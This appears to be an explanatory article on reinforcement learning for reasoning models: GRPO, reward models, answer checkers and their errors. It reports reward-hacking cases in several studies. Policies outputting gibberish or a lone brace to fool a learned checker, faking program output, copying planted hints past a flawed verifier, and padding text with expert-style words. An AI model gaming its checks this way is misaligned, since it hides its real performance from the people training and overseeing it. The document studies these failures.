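# Composite rewards for reasoning models: combining a learned plausibility score with an exact-match answer check

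## How a reasoning model is trained on a combined reward

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. One of the most important stages in training it is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each attempt a rollout. A rollout consists of a rationale (the written reasoning) and a final answer.

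A simple program computes the answer check, m, which is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. A second trained model reads the reasoning and produces the learned plausibility score, s, which rates how sound, convincing or expert-like the reasoning looks. Either can be used as the reward, and a composite reward computes a single number from both. Because m depends only on the final answer, s is the only part of the composite that assesses the reasoning, and it may be inaccurate.

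### One prompt through a training step

Suppose a training prompt asks for 16/64 in lowest terms. Real training problems are much harder, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with a small one. The policy picks each next word at random from a set of probabilities, so repeated attempts at the same prompt come out differently. Four rollouts might run as follows:

- A divides top and bottom by 16 and answers 1/4.
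- B strikes out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64 and answers 1/4.
- C divides top and bottom by 8, stops there, and answers 2/8.
- D tries to halve both numbers, writes 8/36 by a slip, and answers 2/9.

The reference answer is 1/4, so the answer check returns 1, 1, 0, 0.

An algorithm must now turn these marks into a change in the policy. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, still describes as widely used. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, judged each reward against the prediction of an additional network, typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO does without that network. It compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same prompt, which together form the group. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

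Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / sd

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and mean and sd are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, both are 0.5, so A and B each get (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and C and D each get (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Koyluoglu uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger and gives ±0.87 for the same group.

The update then raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in A and B and lowers the probability of those in C and D, in proportion to the advantages. When the reward covers the whole response, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so the digit-striking in B is reinforced as strongly as the correct division in A. To keep the update small, GRPO removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its value at sampling time, and a penalty term discourages drift away from a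 reference copy of the model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran this loop on a large scale to train R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each of 10,400 steps, the company sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, 512 in all. The reward was a rule-based accuracy check plus a term for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

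*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that these relative advantages always sum to zero within a group. With a right-or-wrong reward, a correct rollout gets a larger advantage when success is rarer, equal to the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts. One success among eight attempts therefore gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, while each success in an even split gets 1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out a drawback, which is that if the lone success was a lucky guess, training strongly reinforces that guess.

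Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update from one prompt equals the standard deviation of its rollouts' marks multiplied by the contrast between the correct and incorrect rollouts. For a group of eight rollouts, the standard deviation is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one is correct, and zero when none or all are correct.

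### Saturated groups and the sparse reward

Suppose all four rollouts had answered 1/4. Each reward would be 1, and so would the mean. The standard deviation would be zero, so the formula would give zero divided by zero, and implementations set the advantages to zero in this case. The same happens when all four rollouts fail. Such a group is saturated, meaning that m alone produces no update from it, however much the rationales differ.

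The chance that a group saturates, meaning its rollouts are all correct or all wrong, depends on how hard the prompt is for the policy. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G rollouts saturates with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a group of eight, this is under 1% when p = 0.5 and 66% when p = 0.05. In the second case, doubling the group to sixteen only lowers it to 44%.

Saturation is common. Koyluoglu had an untrained model with 1.7 billion parameters attempt 37,970 mathematics prompts eight times each, and the attempts were all right or all wrong on 51.4% of the prompts. Bay and Yearick put the rate at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection with recorded solve rates. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that training checkpoints with a larger share of all-wrong groups performed worse (correlation −0.86). This is weak evidence of cause, since a weaker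 model fails more prompts in the first place.

Some remedies keep the reward but change which prompts the policy trains on. DAPO generates rollouts, discards the saturated groups and samples more until the batch is full. Koyluoglu's method predicts before generation which prompts will give mixed results, and it reached the same accuracy as DAPO with about half the rollouts. As Koyluoglu notes, no selection method can produce an update from a prompt that the policy never solves.

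Researchers call the answer check sparse mainly because it returns one of two values, and many groups contain only one of them. The word can also mean that an outcome reward is zero at every token except the last, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) sets out formally. A rationale may be thousands of tokens long, and a 0 at the end does not show where it went wrong.

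### The learned score

A learned score can separate rollouts that m leaves tied. The classic source is a reward model. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the construction: developers take a language model, remove its final layer for predicting words, and train it to read a prompt and a response and output one number. The training data are preference pairs, each a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

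loss = −log sigmoid(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

The sigmoid function turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the chosen response is preferred. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

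The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged. A pair scored 102 and 101 fits the data as well as a pair scored 2 and 1. The raw output of such a model therefore has no natural zero and no upper limit, whereas the exact-match result m is always 0 or 1. OpenAI set a zero by shifting its reward model until human-written demonstrations averaged 0. Combining the learned score s with m also requires settling the scale. Other learned scores come from models that judge single steps or models that train alongside the policy, and some of these have a fixed range.

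Researchers call learned scores "dense" in two senses. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) mean that the score is graded and can take any value on a continuum, while the answer check has only two. In the literature on process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, "dense" means that the model receives several rewards during a response instead of one at the end. The two senses are independent. An ordinary reward model gives a graded score but only one per response, and a step-by-step judge may return only a yes or no for each step.

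*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines a learned plausibility score with an exact-match answer check. Its scorer, a discriminator trained together with the policy, cuts each rationale into slices of up to about 320 tokens and marks each slice 1 if it is logically sound and 0 if it is not. The score s is the mean of these marks, so a rationale with four sound slices out of five gets 0.8. The policy receives one graded number for the whole response rather than a separate reward for each slice.

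A learned score lets GRPO distinguish between rollouts in a saturated group, where the answer check gives every rollout the same reward. For example, four wrong rollouts might have learned scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, while the answer check gives all four 0. Computed from the learned score s alone, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the policy moves towards the wrong rollouts whose reasoning scored higher. Liu and colleagues count this among the benefits of their method.

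However, scores of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47 give the same four advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation scales any spread to the same size. If the differences between those scores are noise, the policy gets a full-sized update in a random direction. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, would make the update from these closer scores a tenth as large, but the textbook notes that this also gives less weight to hard questions where only a few attempts succeed.

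The other worry about s is reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. DeepSeek observed that neural reward models were open to hacking in large-scale training, so it did not use them for reasoning tasks. It did use them for general requests such as writing, but it applied the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on it for longer risked reward hacking.

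### Rationale quality and factual consistency

Accuracy is the share of final answers that pass the check. The quality of the reasoning needs a more careful definition. It has two parts, and reasoning can be strong on one and weak on the other.

Rationale quality means that the steps are valid and readable, that they support the answer, and that the model actually used them to reach it. Rollout B fails on validity. Striking out a shared digit is not a valid way to simplify a fraction, and it gives the right value for 16/64 only by coincidence. Doing the same to 13/34 gives 1/4, which is wrong. A policy that learns this step from B will fail on other problems, yet m gives B the same score as A.

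Similar cases occur in harder material. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a question about how a mute on the bridge changes the parameters of a violin model. The argument was faulty, and the answer was correct only because the added mass also happens to lower the parameter in question. How often correct answers come with flawed reasoning depends on what counts as a flaw. Of 24 correct responses with some reasoning error in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. In the other 22, the errors were in side remarks or abandoned attempts, or were slips that did not affect the conclusion. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) gave low process scores to 66 of 996 correct answers (6.6%). *PRO-Step* (2026), which counts any flawed intermediate step, found such steps in 19.8% of the responses preferred on a retrieval task when selecting by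 final answer alone.

A rationale can also fail on readability alone. R1-Zero's rationales were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek later added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. The last part of the definition, that the model used the steps, is the hardest to observe because a model may settle on an answer early and then write a tidy derivation that it didn't use to reach that answer.

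Factual consistency means that the statements in a rationale and answer agree with known facts, or with a source supplied in the prompt. Asked whether Australia's capital lies north of Melbourne, a model might reason that the capital is Sydney, that Sydney is at about 34° south and Melbourne at about 38° south, and that the capital is therefore farther north. The inferences are valid, and the answer is correct because the real capital, Canberra, is also north of Melbourne, but the premise that Sydney is the capital is false. The answer check returns 1, and a scorer that mainly checks whether the steps follow from one another may well score the rationale highly too. The failure can be plainer when the prompt supplies a source. For example, a medical record might give a dose of 50 mg while the rationale reasons correctly from 500 mg. Pan and colleagues cite findings that factual errors are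 frequent in language models' reasoning.

### The design question

Suppose a reasonably good scorer gives the four fraction rollouts the learned scores below. The advantages show the effect each signal would have on its own.

| Rollout | m | Advantage from m | s | Advantage from s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: valid division, 1/4 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.9 | +1.30 |
| B: strikes out digits, 1/4 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.2 | −1.30 |
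| C: valid but unfinished, 2/8 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.7 | +0.56 |
| D: arithmetic slip, 2/9 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.4 | −0.56 |

The signals agree on A and D. They disagree on B, which has the right answer but a worthless argument, and on C, which has sound steps but an answer that fails the check. GRPO needs a single reward for each rollout, so the designer has to decide in advance how the formula that combines m and s will score these cases.

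Liu and colleagues use a weighted sum, λ1·m + λ2·s, where λ1 and λ2 set how much each signal counts. Other designs limit when s counts or how far it can move the reward. Tao and colleagues report that simply blending a reward model's scores with a binary check often destabilizes training, and they call the design of an effective combination an open question. In the four rollouts above, the choice of design determines how much reward B loses for its bad argument and whether C gains any for good steps that ended in a wrong answer.

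## What an exact-match check catches and what it misses

The exact-match result m is more reliable than the plausibility score s, and designs that combine them usually treat it that way, but the program that computes m from a model's text makes mistakes. It can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Rule-based checks often produce false negatives and rarely produce false positives, but false positives can do far more damage in training.

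### Extract, normalise, compare

The program first extracts the final answer from the response, usually by looking for a marker such as a box drawn in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics. It then normalises the answer by removing spaces, dollar signs and similar differences in notation. Finally, it compares the result with the reference answer. An exact-match check does this character by character. Other checkers convert both answers to numbers and allow a small difference, or convert them to algebraic expressions and test whether these are equal.

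Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often these steps go wrong. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, then ran the rewritten forms through four widely used checkers. Any rejection had to be an error, so nobody needed to judge individual cases. The worst checker accepted 53.8% of the rewritten forms, and the best accepted 95.2%.

Extraction fails when the program doesn't search the part of the response that contains the answer. Checkers accepted between 0% and 75.1% of correct answers inside a LaTeX box, partly because some are not meant to handle boxes. Normalisation caused most of the remaining problems. In the default setting of math-verify, a popular open-source library, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures on forms the library is meant to handle. Typically, an expression passed on its own but failed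 when followed by a full stop. Two settings of the library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs.

The errors a checker makes in the last step depend on how it compares answers. The string-based checker rejected 25.4% of answers that had been rewritten from a fraction to a decimal or the reverse. A checker that allowed a relative difference of one part in 10,000 accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000, and none when the reference was smaller.

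In the fraction example, an algebraic checker would accept 2/8 because it equals 1/4. In the audit, math-verify accepted all 2,062 unreduced forms. Rollout C, which stopped at 2/8, would then get m = 1 even though the prompt asked for lowest terms. The group's marks would be 1, 1, 1, 0, and C's advantage would change from −1 to +0.58.

Xin's percentages are useful for comparing checkers. They do not measure the share of correct answers rejected in a training run, because stray full stops and unreduced fractions are more common in the audit than in models' answers.

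### Correct answers that the check rejects

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on sampled model responses to problems from four mathematical training sets. GPT-4o labelled each response as right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human judgements on 1,000 examples. The checkers had a precision above 99%, so almost everything they accepted was correct. Their recall, the share of correct responses they accepted, averaged 86% and dropped to 78% on a harder dataset. For example, a rule-based checker may reject "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger, because stronger models solve more of the complex problems that the rules misjudge.

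In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a common checker had marked wrong. Two language models both judged 38.5% of these to be correct. The checker had most often rejected them because the answer or the reference contained ordinary language.

A false negative distorts the whole group in GRPO. If two of four rollouts are right and the check rejects one of them, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 0. The accepted rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the rejected one gets −0.58, so the update makes a correct response less probable. If only one rollout is right and the check rejects it, the group saturates and produces no update. Early in one training run, Xu and colleagues found that the check marked every rollout wrong for 50% of the prompts, while the language models did so for 35%. Some of the saturation that a learned score is meant to reduce therefore comes from errors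 in the check.

It is less clear how much rejecting correct answers hurts performance by the end of training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums of decimal numbers with a check that rejected correct answers whenever the response contained a certain LaTeX marker. The models stopped using the marker and then reached about the same performance as under a perfect check. Huang and colleagues found a more lasting loss. Training with rules alone reached an average of 55.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, while adding a second, model-based check raised this to 57.3, and longer training did not close the gap. The results probably differ because a model can easily drop a marker, but may have no dependable way to match the accepted form when the reference answer is a phrase or a complicated expression.

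Tao and colleagues compared rules with learned judges on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues assembled because the answers are hard to check. Three language models answered each problem, which gave 750 responses. The rates in the table are from Tao and colleagues. The counts follow from those rates and imply that about 386 responses were correct and 364 were wrong.

| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted |
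|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: math_reward (verl) | 10.1% | 0.3% | 39 | 1 |
| Rules: math_verify (library) | 38.6% | 1.6% | 149 | 6 |
| Rules: math_verify (verl) | 68.4% | 0.0% | 264 | 0 |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 191 | 23 |
| Reward model, score of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% | 354 | 169 |
| Reward model, score of 3 or more | 84.2% | 33.5% | 325 | 122 |
| Reward model, score of 5 or more | 73.8% | 23.9% | 285 | 87 |
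| Reward model, score of 7 or more | 62.4% | 18.1% | 241 | 66 |

The strictest rules rejected nine out of ten correct responses, and the choice between two programs with nearly the same name changed recall by 30 points. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, recovered most of the missed responses at its lowest threshold, but it also accepted almost half of the wrong ones. Raising the threshold did not make it better than the best rules. At a threshold of 7, it accepted fewer correct responses than math_verify in the training library verl, and it accepted 66 wrong responses while math_verify accepted none. Tao and colleagues concluded that rules should control the reward and the learned score should only refine it.

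Exact match can also mislead as a measure of progress. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a small language model with GRPO to answer questions about supplied passages. The reward was the probability that a judge model, SanSi, assigned to each answer. They used exact match only for evaluation, on 3,000 test questions, and had another language model grade the same answers by meaning.

SanSi passes a question through its layers several times, and the experimenters varied the number of passes. When they took the reward after one pass, exact match fell from 32.5% to 9.6%, but the share of answers graded correct hardly changed (37.0% to 37.5%). The average answer grew from 2.6 words to 5.5. The reward was better after eight passes, and the share graded correct rose to 52.1%, while exact match was 32.2%. Exact match alone would have shown a large drop in the first case and no improvement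 in the second.

A typical long answer was "Dr. Socrates (1935)" when the reference was "Dr. Socrates". If exact match had been the reward, the policy would probably have learned to leave out the year, much as the models trained on decimal sums dropped the LaTeX marker.

### Softer checks

One replacement for exact match is token-level F1, which gives credit for shared words. It combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference (P) with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer (R):

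F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For "Dr. Socrates (1935)", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8, while exact match gives 0. In *LeTS*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used F1 to train a model that searches for documents while it reasons. They chose it because earlier work had linked exact match to reward hacking. Their outcome reward was 0.9·F1 + 0.1 if the response was in the correct format and 0 if it was not. In the correct format, this answer would earn 0.82.

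F1 gives partial credit to wrong answers. If the reference is "10 June 1935" and the model answers "12 June 1935", two of the three words match, so F1 is 0.67 and the reward is 0.70. The wrong date gets almost as high a reward as the correct film title with its year. In a group where every answer is wrong, F1 can also push the policy towards whichever answer shares the most words with the reference. F1 also still penalises longer answers. In the single-pass SanSi run, average F1 fell from 39.5 to 29.1 although the share of correct answers held steady.

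A model-based checker checks whether the response agrees with the reference, so it can treat 3 hours and 180 minutes as the same answer. Huang and colleagues obtained their 2.3-point gain with a hybrid that applied rules first and used a small language model to recheck only the answers the rules rejected. On fixed test data, the hybrid raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%.

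They then fine-tuned the small model as a checker. On the examples that the rules had rejected, its recall improved from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But it did worse in training. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses did not rise and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish, which the checker accepted as a correct answer.

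Not all learned checkers had this weakness. Huang and colleagues tested some that output a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Empty symbols fooled these 0.2% of the time, against 29.5% for the fine-tuned checker. In a training run with one of them, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. A model-based check can therefore work, but it exposes m to the same risk of reward hacking that makes designers cautious about s. Accuracy on a fixed test set does not measure the size of that risk.

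### Wrong answers that the check accepts

Training can reduce false negatives, because the policy can learn to write answers in forms that the check accepts, but it makes false positives more frequent, because it rewards the wrong answers that the check accepts.

In experiments on decimal sums, Egashira and colleagues also tried checks that accepted certain wrong answers. When the check accepted answers close to the true value, nearly all wrong answers were passing by about step 50, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with a perfect check. Accuracy also stalled when the check accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", but it fell almost to zero when the word was "python". The models had learned to write something that looked like a program and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic. The share of wrong answers accepted at the start did not predict whether accuracy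 would stall or collapse.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, examined the same danger with GRPO. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on an automatic check.) Their task has the model replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, according to a table in the prompt. If 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 11, the input 121122 gives 211121211111. A correct answer must have all twelve digits right, but the check looked only at the last two, so it accepted 1,024 strings for each prompt, 1,023 of them wrong. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

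The experimenters first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the check would reject. They then ran GRPO with five random seeds, each for 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight rollouts per prompt. On test prompts, average acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs moved in the same direction.

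The relation between the figures is simple. If p is the share of responses that the check accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, then

correctness = p(1 − q)

The value of q rose from 56.2% at the start to 97.8% at the end. Acceptance had little room left to grow, and the shift towards copied hints outweighed its growth. GRPO did not counteract the shift, because a copied hint and a correct solution in the same group have the same reward and therefore the same advantage.

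Moya and colleagues show mathematically that two effects determine whether q grows. First, accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so a larger share reinforces them more strongly. Second, the update that separates correct responses from rejected ones may also make accepted errors more or less likely. In a simpler simulation, correctness kept rising when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then declined at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

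They also prove that a monitor cannot detect the problem from the training record alone, because the prompts, responses, marks and gradients would be identical whether the accepted responses were right or wrong. The monitor needs outside information about correctness. When the experimenters revealed the true labels for a random quarter of the accepted responses and used them to correct the updates, the model reached 95.2% correctness. A learned score might supply such information, but only to the extent that it tracks correctness. The reward model in the table above passed 18% of wrong responses even at its strictest threshold.

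The experiment shows that this mechanism can occur but doesn't estimate how often it does. The experimenters designed the flaw in the check, put the means of exploiting it into every prompt, and taught the model to copy hints before GRPO began. Rule-based checks of mathematical answers accept far fewer wrong responses, at most 1.6% in the comparison by Tao and colleagues. But the tolerance that let 10,001 pass for 10,000 is the same type of flaw, because a policy could exploit it on every large number.

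### Before the answer

Moya and colleagues asked the model to write out each replacement before giving the twelve digits, but neither the flawed check nor their own standard of correctness covered those steps. A response that got all six replacements wrong would still count as correct if it ended with the right string.

The same is true of any answer check, however accurate. The check still gives the reasoning some supervision, because methods that often lead to wrong answers receive less reward over many prompts. One such method is striking out a shared digit, as rollout B did. Apart from trivial cases, it works for only four proper fractions made of two-digit numbers (16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98), so a varied set of problems would soon discourage it.

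Faults that leave the answer unchanged, such as the false premise about Australia's capital or R1-Zero's switches of language, escape this pressure.

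## Where the learned plausibility score comes from and what it measures

A learned score takes into account the text that the answer check ignores, so in principle it can respond to a false premise or an invalid step. Whether it does depends on its training labels. Researchers use similar words, such as "quality" or "plausibility", for many scorers that learn from different labels and estimate different things.

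| Scorer | Input | Training labels | Output | What the number estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained reward model | Prompt and whole response | Pairs of responses, one preferred | Any real number | How likely the response is to win a comparison |
| Process reward model | Prompt and the steps so far | Marks on steps, from people or from sampled continuations | 0 to 1 for each step | Whether the step is correct, or how likely the solution is to succeed from there |
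| Prompted language-model judge | Prompt, one or more responses, written criteria | None for the task, or human preferences if developers train it further | A verdict, or a rating on a stated scale | How well the response meets the criteria |
| Single-statement scorer | One sentence | True and false statements | 0 to 1 | Whether the sentence is true |
| Discriminator | A rationale or part of one | Membership of one of two sets, such as expert and policy text | 0 to 1, often converted to log-odds | Which set the text belongs to |

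### Reward models and prompted judges

When people compare two chat responses, their choices reflect tone, length and helpfulness as well as accuracy. Developers of reward models for mathematics often label responses by whether the answer is correct instead. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) sampled several responses to each problem and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to predict m from the text of a response, without seeing the reference answer. It favours sound reasoning only to the extent that sound reasoning accompanies correct answers in the training pairs.

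Their loss adds a term to the usual one, with λ setting its strength:

loss = −log sigmoid(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) + λ(s(chosen) + s(rejected))²

The extra term sets the zero point of the scores, which the usual loss does not determine. It adds 41,209λ to the loss for a pair scored 102 and 101, and nothing for a pair scored 0.5 and −0.5.

A prompted judge needs no training labels for the task. In the same work, a judge rates each solution from 0 to 3 on four criteria: whether the steps are relevant, whether they support the conclusion, whether the response follows the instructions, and whether the writing is free of repetition and mixed languages. The score is the total divided by 12. A solution whose steps only partly support its conclusion might get 3, 2, 3 and 3, for a score of 0.92, just 0.08 below the maximum.

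Prompting alone can also produce a poor judge. Di and colleagues built pairs of correct and incorrect responses to MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. The small model Qwen3-4B picked the correct response 48.45% of the time, no better than chance, and GPT-4.1, a larger model from 2025, did so 72.67% of the time. The reward model that Di and colleagues trained from Qwen3-4B reached 81.37% on these new problems, well below the 98.89% it reached on its own data.

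### Scoring steps

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers use the name "process reward model" for two kinds of model. One estimates whether a step is correct. The other estimates the chance of reaching the right answer if a model continues from that step.

Annotators can create training data for a model of step correctness by marking the first wrong step in each solution. All the steps before it count as correct. Later steps are harder to label, because a step can follow validly from a false result. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a common convention of marking all these later steps as incorrect.

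Developers can use Monte Carlo estimation to label steps without marking them by hand. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a language model complete it N times, and count the number of completions, K, that reach the right answer. The step's label is either K/N or a hard label, which is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes both. The process reward model then learns to predict each step's label.

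These labels are noisy when N is small. If the true chance of success from a step is 0.5 and N is 8, the label will be 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, 29% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) addresses this noise by treating K as a random count. Hard marks have a different problem, because they count a step as correct if even one completion succeeds. With eight completions, that happens 57% of the time even when the true chance of success is only 0.1.

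More completions would reduce the noise, but the label would still depend on the model that writes them. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a process reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels learns the completing model's chance of success rather than whether the step is correct. *GenPRM* (2025) observes that a correct step on a hard problem can get a low label because the completing model cannot finish the solution. A wrong step can also get a high label if the completing model notices the mistake and recovers.

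A popular shortcut relies on the same assumption. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses binary search to find the first error in a solution. It samples completions from the midpoint and searches the second half if any of them reach the correct answer, or the first half if none do. A 16-step solution with one error takes four rounds instead of sixteen. But if the error is in the first half and even one completion reaches the correct answer by luck, the search continues in the wrong half.

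### Scoring single statements

In *Vera*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model called VERA to estimate whether a single sentence agrees with common sense. Their training set has about 7 million statements from 19 question-answering datasets and two knowledge bases. Each multiple-choice question yields one true statement from the right option and a false one from each wrong option. For each knowledge-base entry, they made three false versions by replacing the subject with a random one, so "sponges absorb water" might become "keys absorb water".

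The training loss has three parts. The first treats each statement separately as true or false. The second compares the statements from one question or entry with each other, which teaches VERA to separate sentences that differ by only a word or two. For example, if the true statement has a raw score of 2 and three false ones have 0, the true one gets a probability of 0.71 and this part of the loss is 0.34. The third pulls the internal representations of true statements together and pushes them away from those of false ones.

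VERA was overconfident, so its developers divide the raw score by a constant before converting it to a number between 0 and 1. With a constant of 2, for example, a raw score of 4 becomes 0.88 instead of 0.98. This doesn't change how statements rank against each other. On benchmarks whose data VERA had not trained on, its accuracy was 82% to 83%. In a preliminary test on commonsense mistakes by ChatGPT, it caught 74% of them, and 91% of the statements it flagged were real mistakes.

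VERA is not meant to judge encyclopedic facts, and its developers give the capital of Slovenia as an example. It is therefore unsuited to detecting the false premise that Sydney is Australia's capital. It also judges a sentence without the question, so a true but irrelevant sentence can score well. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) nevertheless applied it to whole rationales in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, using its score as a plausibility reward alongside a 0/1 reward for the correct answer.

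### Three targets

Apart from VERA, most of these scorers are meant to measure one of three things: whether text looks like an expert's, whether it is likely to end in the right answer, or whether a step is valid. The fraction example shows how these differ. The last row adds a fifth attempt, which reaches 1/4 by halving both numbers four times, with off-topic text between steps.

| Attempt at 16/64 | Looks like expert text | Likely to end in 1/4 | Valid steps |
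|---|---|---|---|
| A: divides by 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: strikes out both 6s | No | Yes | No |
| C: divides by 8 to get 2/8 | Yes | Only if the model goes on | Yes |
| D: halves, but writes 8/36 | Mostly | No | No |
| E: halves four times, with digressions | No | Yes | Yes |

Monte Carlo labeling would give B's bad step a very high score, since almost any completion of it gives 1/4. A scorer that measures expert resemblance would give B a low score, but it would also give E a similarly low score, although E's mathematics is sound. It might also miss D's mistake, a single changed digit in an otherwise textbook-style solution. Only the third target matches the first requirement of rationale quality, that the steps are valid, and it is the hardest to label automatically.

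### Learning a reward from expert reasoning

Discriminators need a set of good examples and a set of bad ones. The simplest choice is to call all expert rationales good and all of the policy's rationales bad. With equal numbers of each, the ideal discriminator outputs

D = p(expert) / (p(expert) + p(policy))

where the two terms are the probabilities that the expert and the policy would write this text. The log-odds of D then reduce to a simple difference:

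log D − log(1 − D) = log p(expert) − log p(policy)

Anything that experts write more often than the policy raises this reward, even if it is unrelated to reasoning. Suppose 60% of expert rationales contain the word "therefore" and 10% of the policy's do, while 90% of expert rationales are valid and 60% of the policy's are. If the two features are independent, an invalid rationale with "therefore" scores log(0.1/0.4) + log(0.6/0.1) = +0.41, while a valid rationale without it scores log(0.9/0.6) + log(0.4/0.9) = −0.41, so the policy would gain more by adding the word than by correcting its reasoning.

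Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their two sets differently to avoid this. Their method, R-AIRL, infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour. The positive set contains the expert rationales and every policy rationale whose answer matches the expert's. The negative set contains policy rationales whose answer differs, along with corrupted copies of expert rationales. Both sets therefore include text in the policy's style and the expert's, so style is a poor guide to the label.

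The corruptions depend on the data. For GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, a program flips an arithmetic sign, shifts a number slightly, or swaps the final answer with an earlier number. For medical and general multiple-choice questions, a language model writes a persuasive argument for each wrong option.

An ablation on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model tested each part of this design. It measured how strongly the reward correlated with correctness and how well it ranked correct responses above wrong ones (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

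| Training sets | Policy accuracy | AUROC | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert against policy | 31% | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| With answer agreement | 56% | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| With answer agreement and all corruptions | 56% | 0.85 | 0.54 |

The full design also cut the reward's correlation with format from 0.28 to 0.11. Answer agreement produced the whole gain in the policy's accuracy, while the corruptions improved only the ranking. Comparing a rollout's answer with the expert's is in effect an answer check, with the expert's answer as the reference, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no external verifier. In the fraction example, B would go into the positive set and C into the negative one. The discriminator could learn that a faulty step may precede a correct answer mainly from corrupted rationales that keep the right answer.

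### One score per token or one per response

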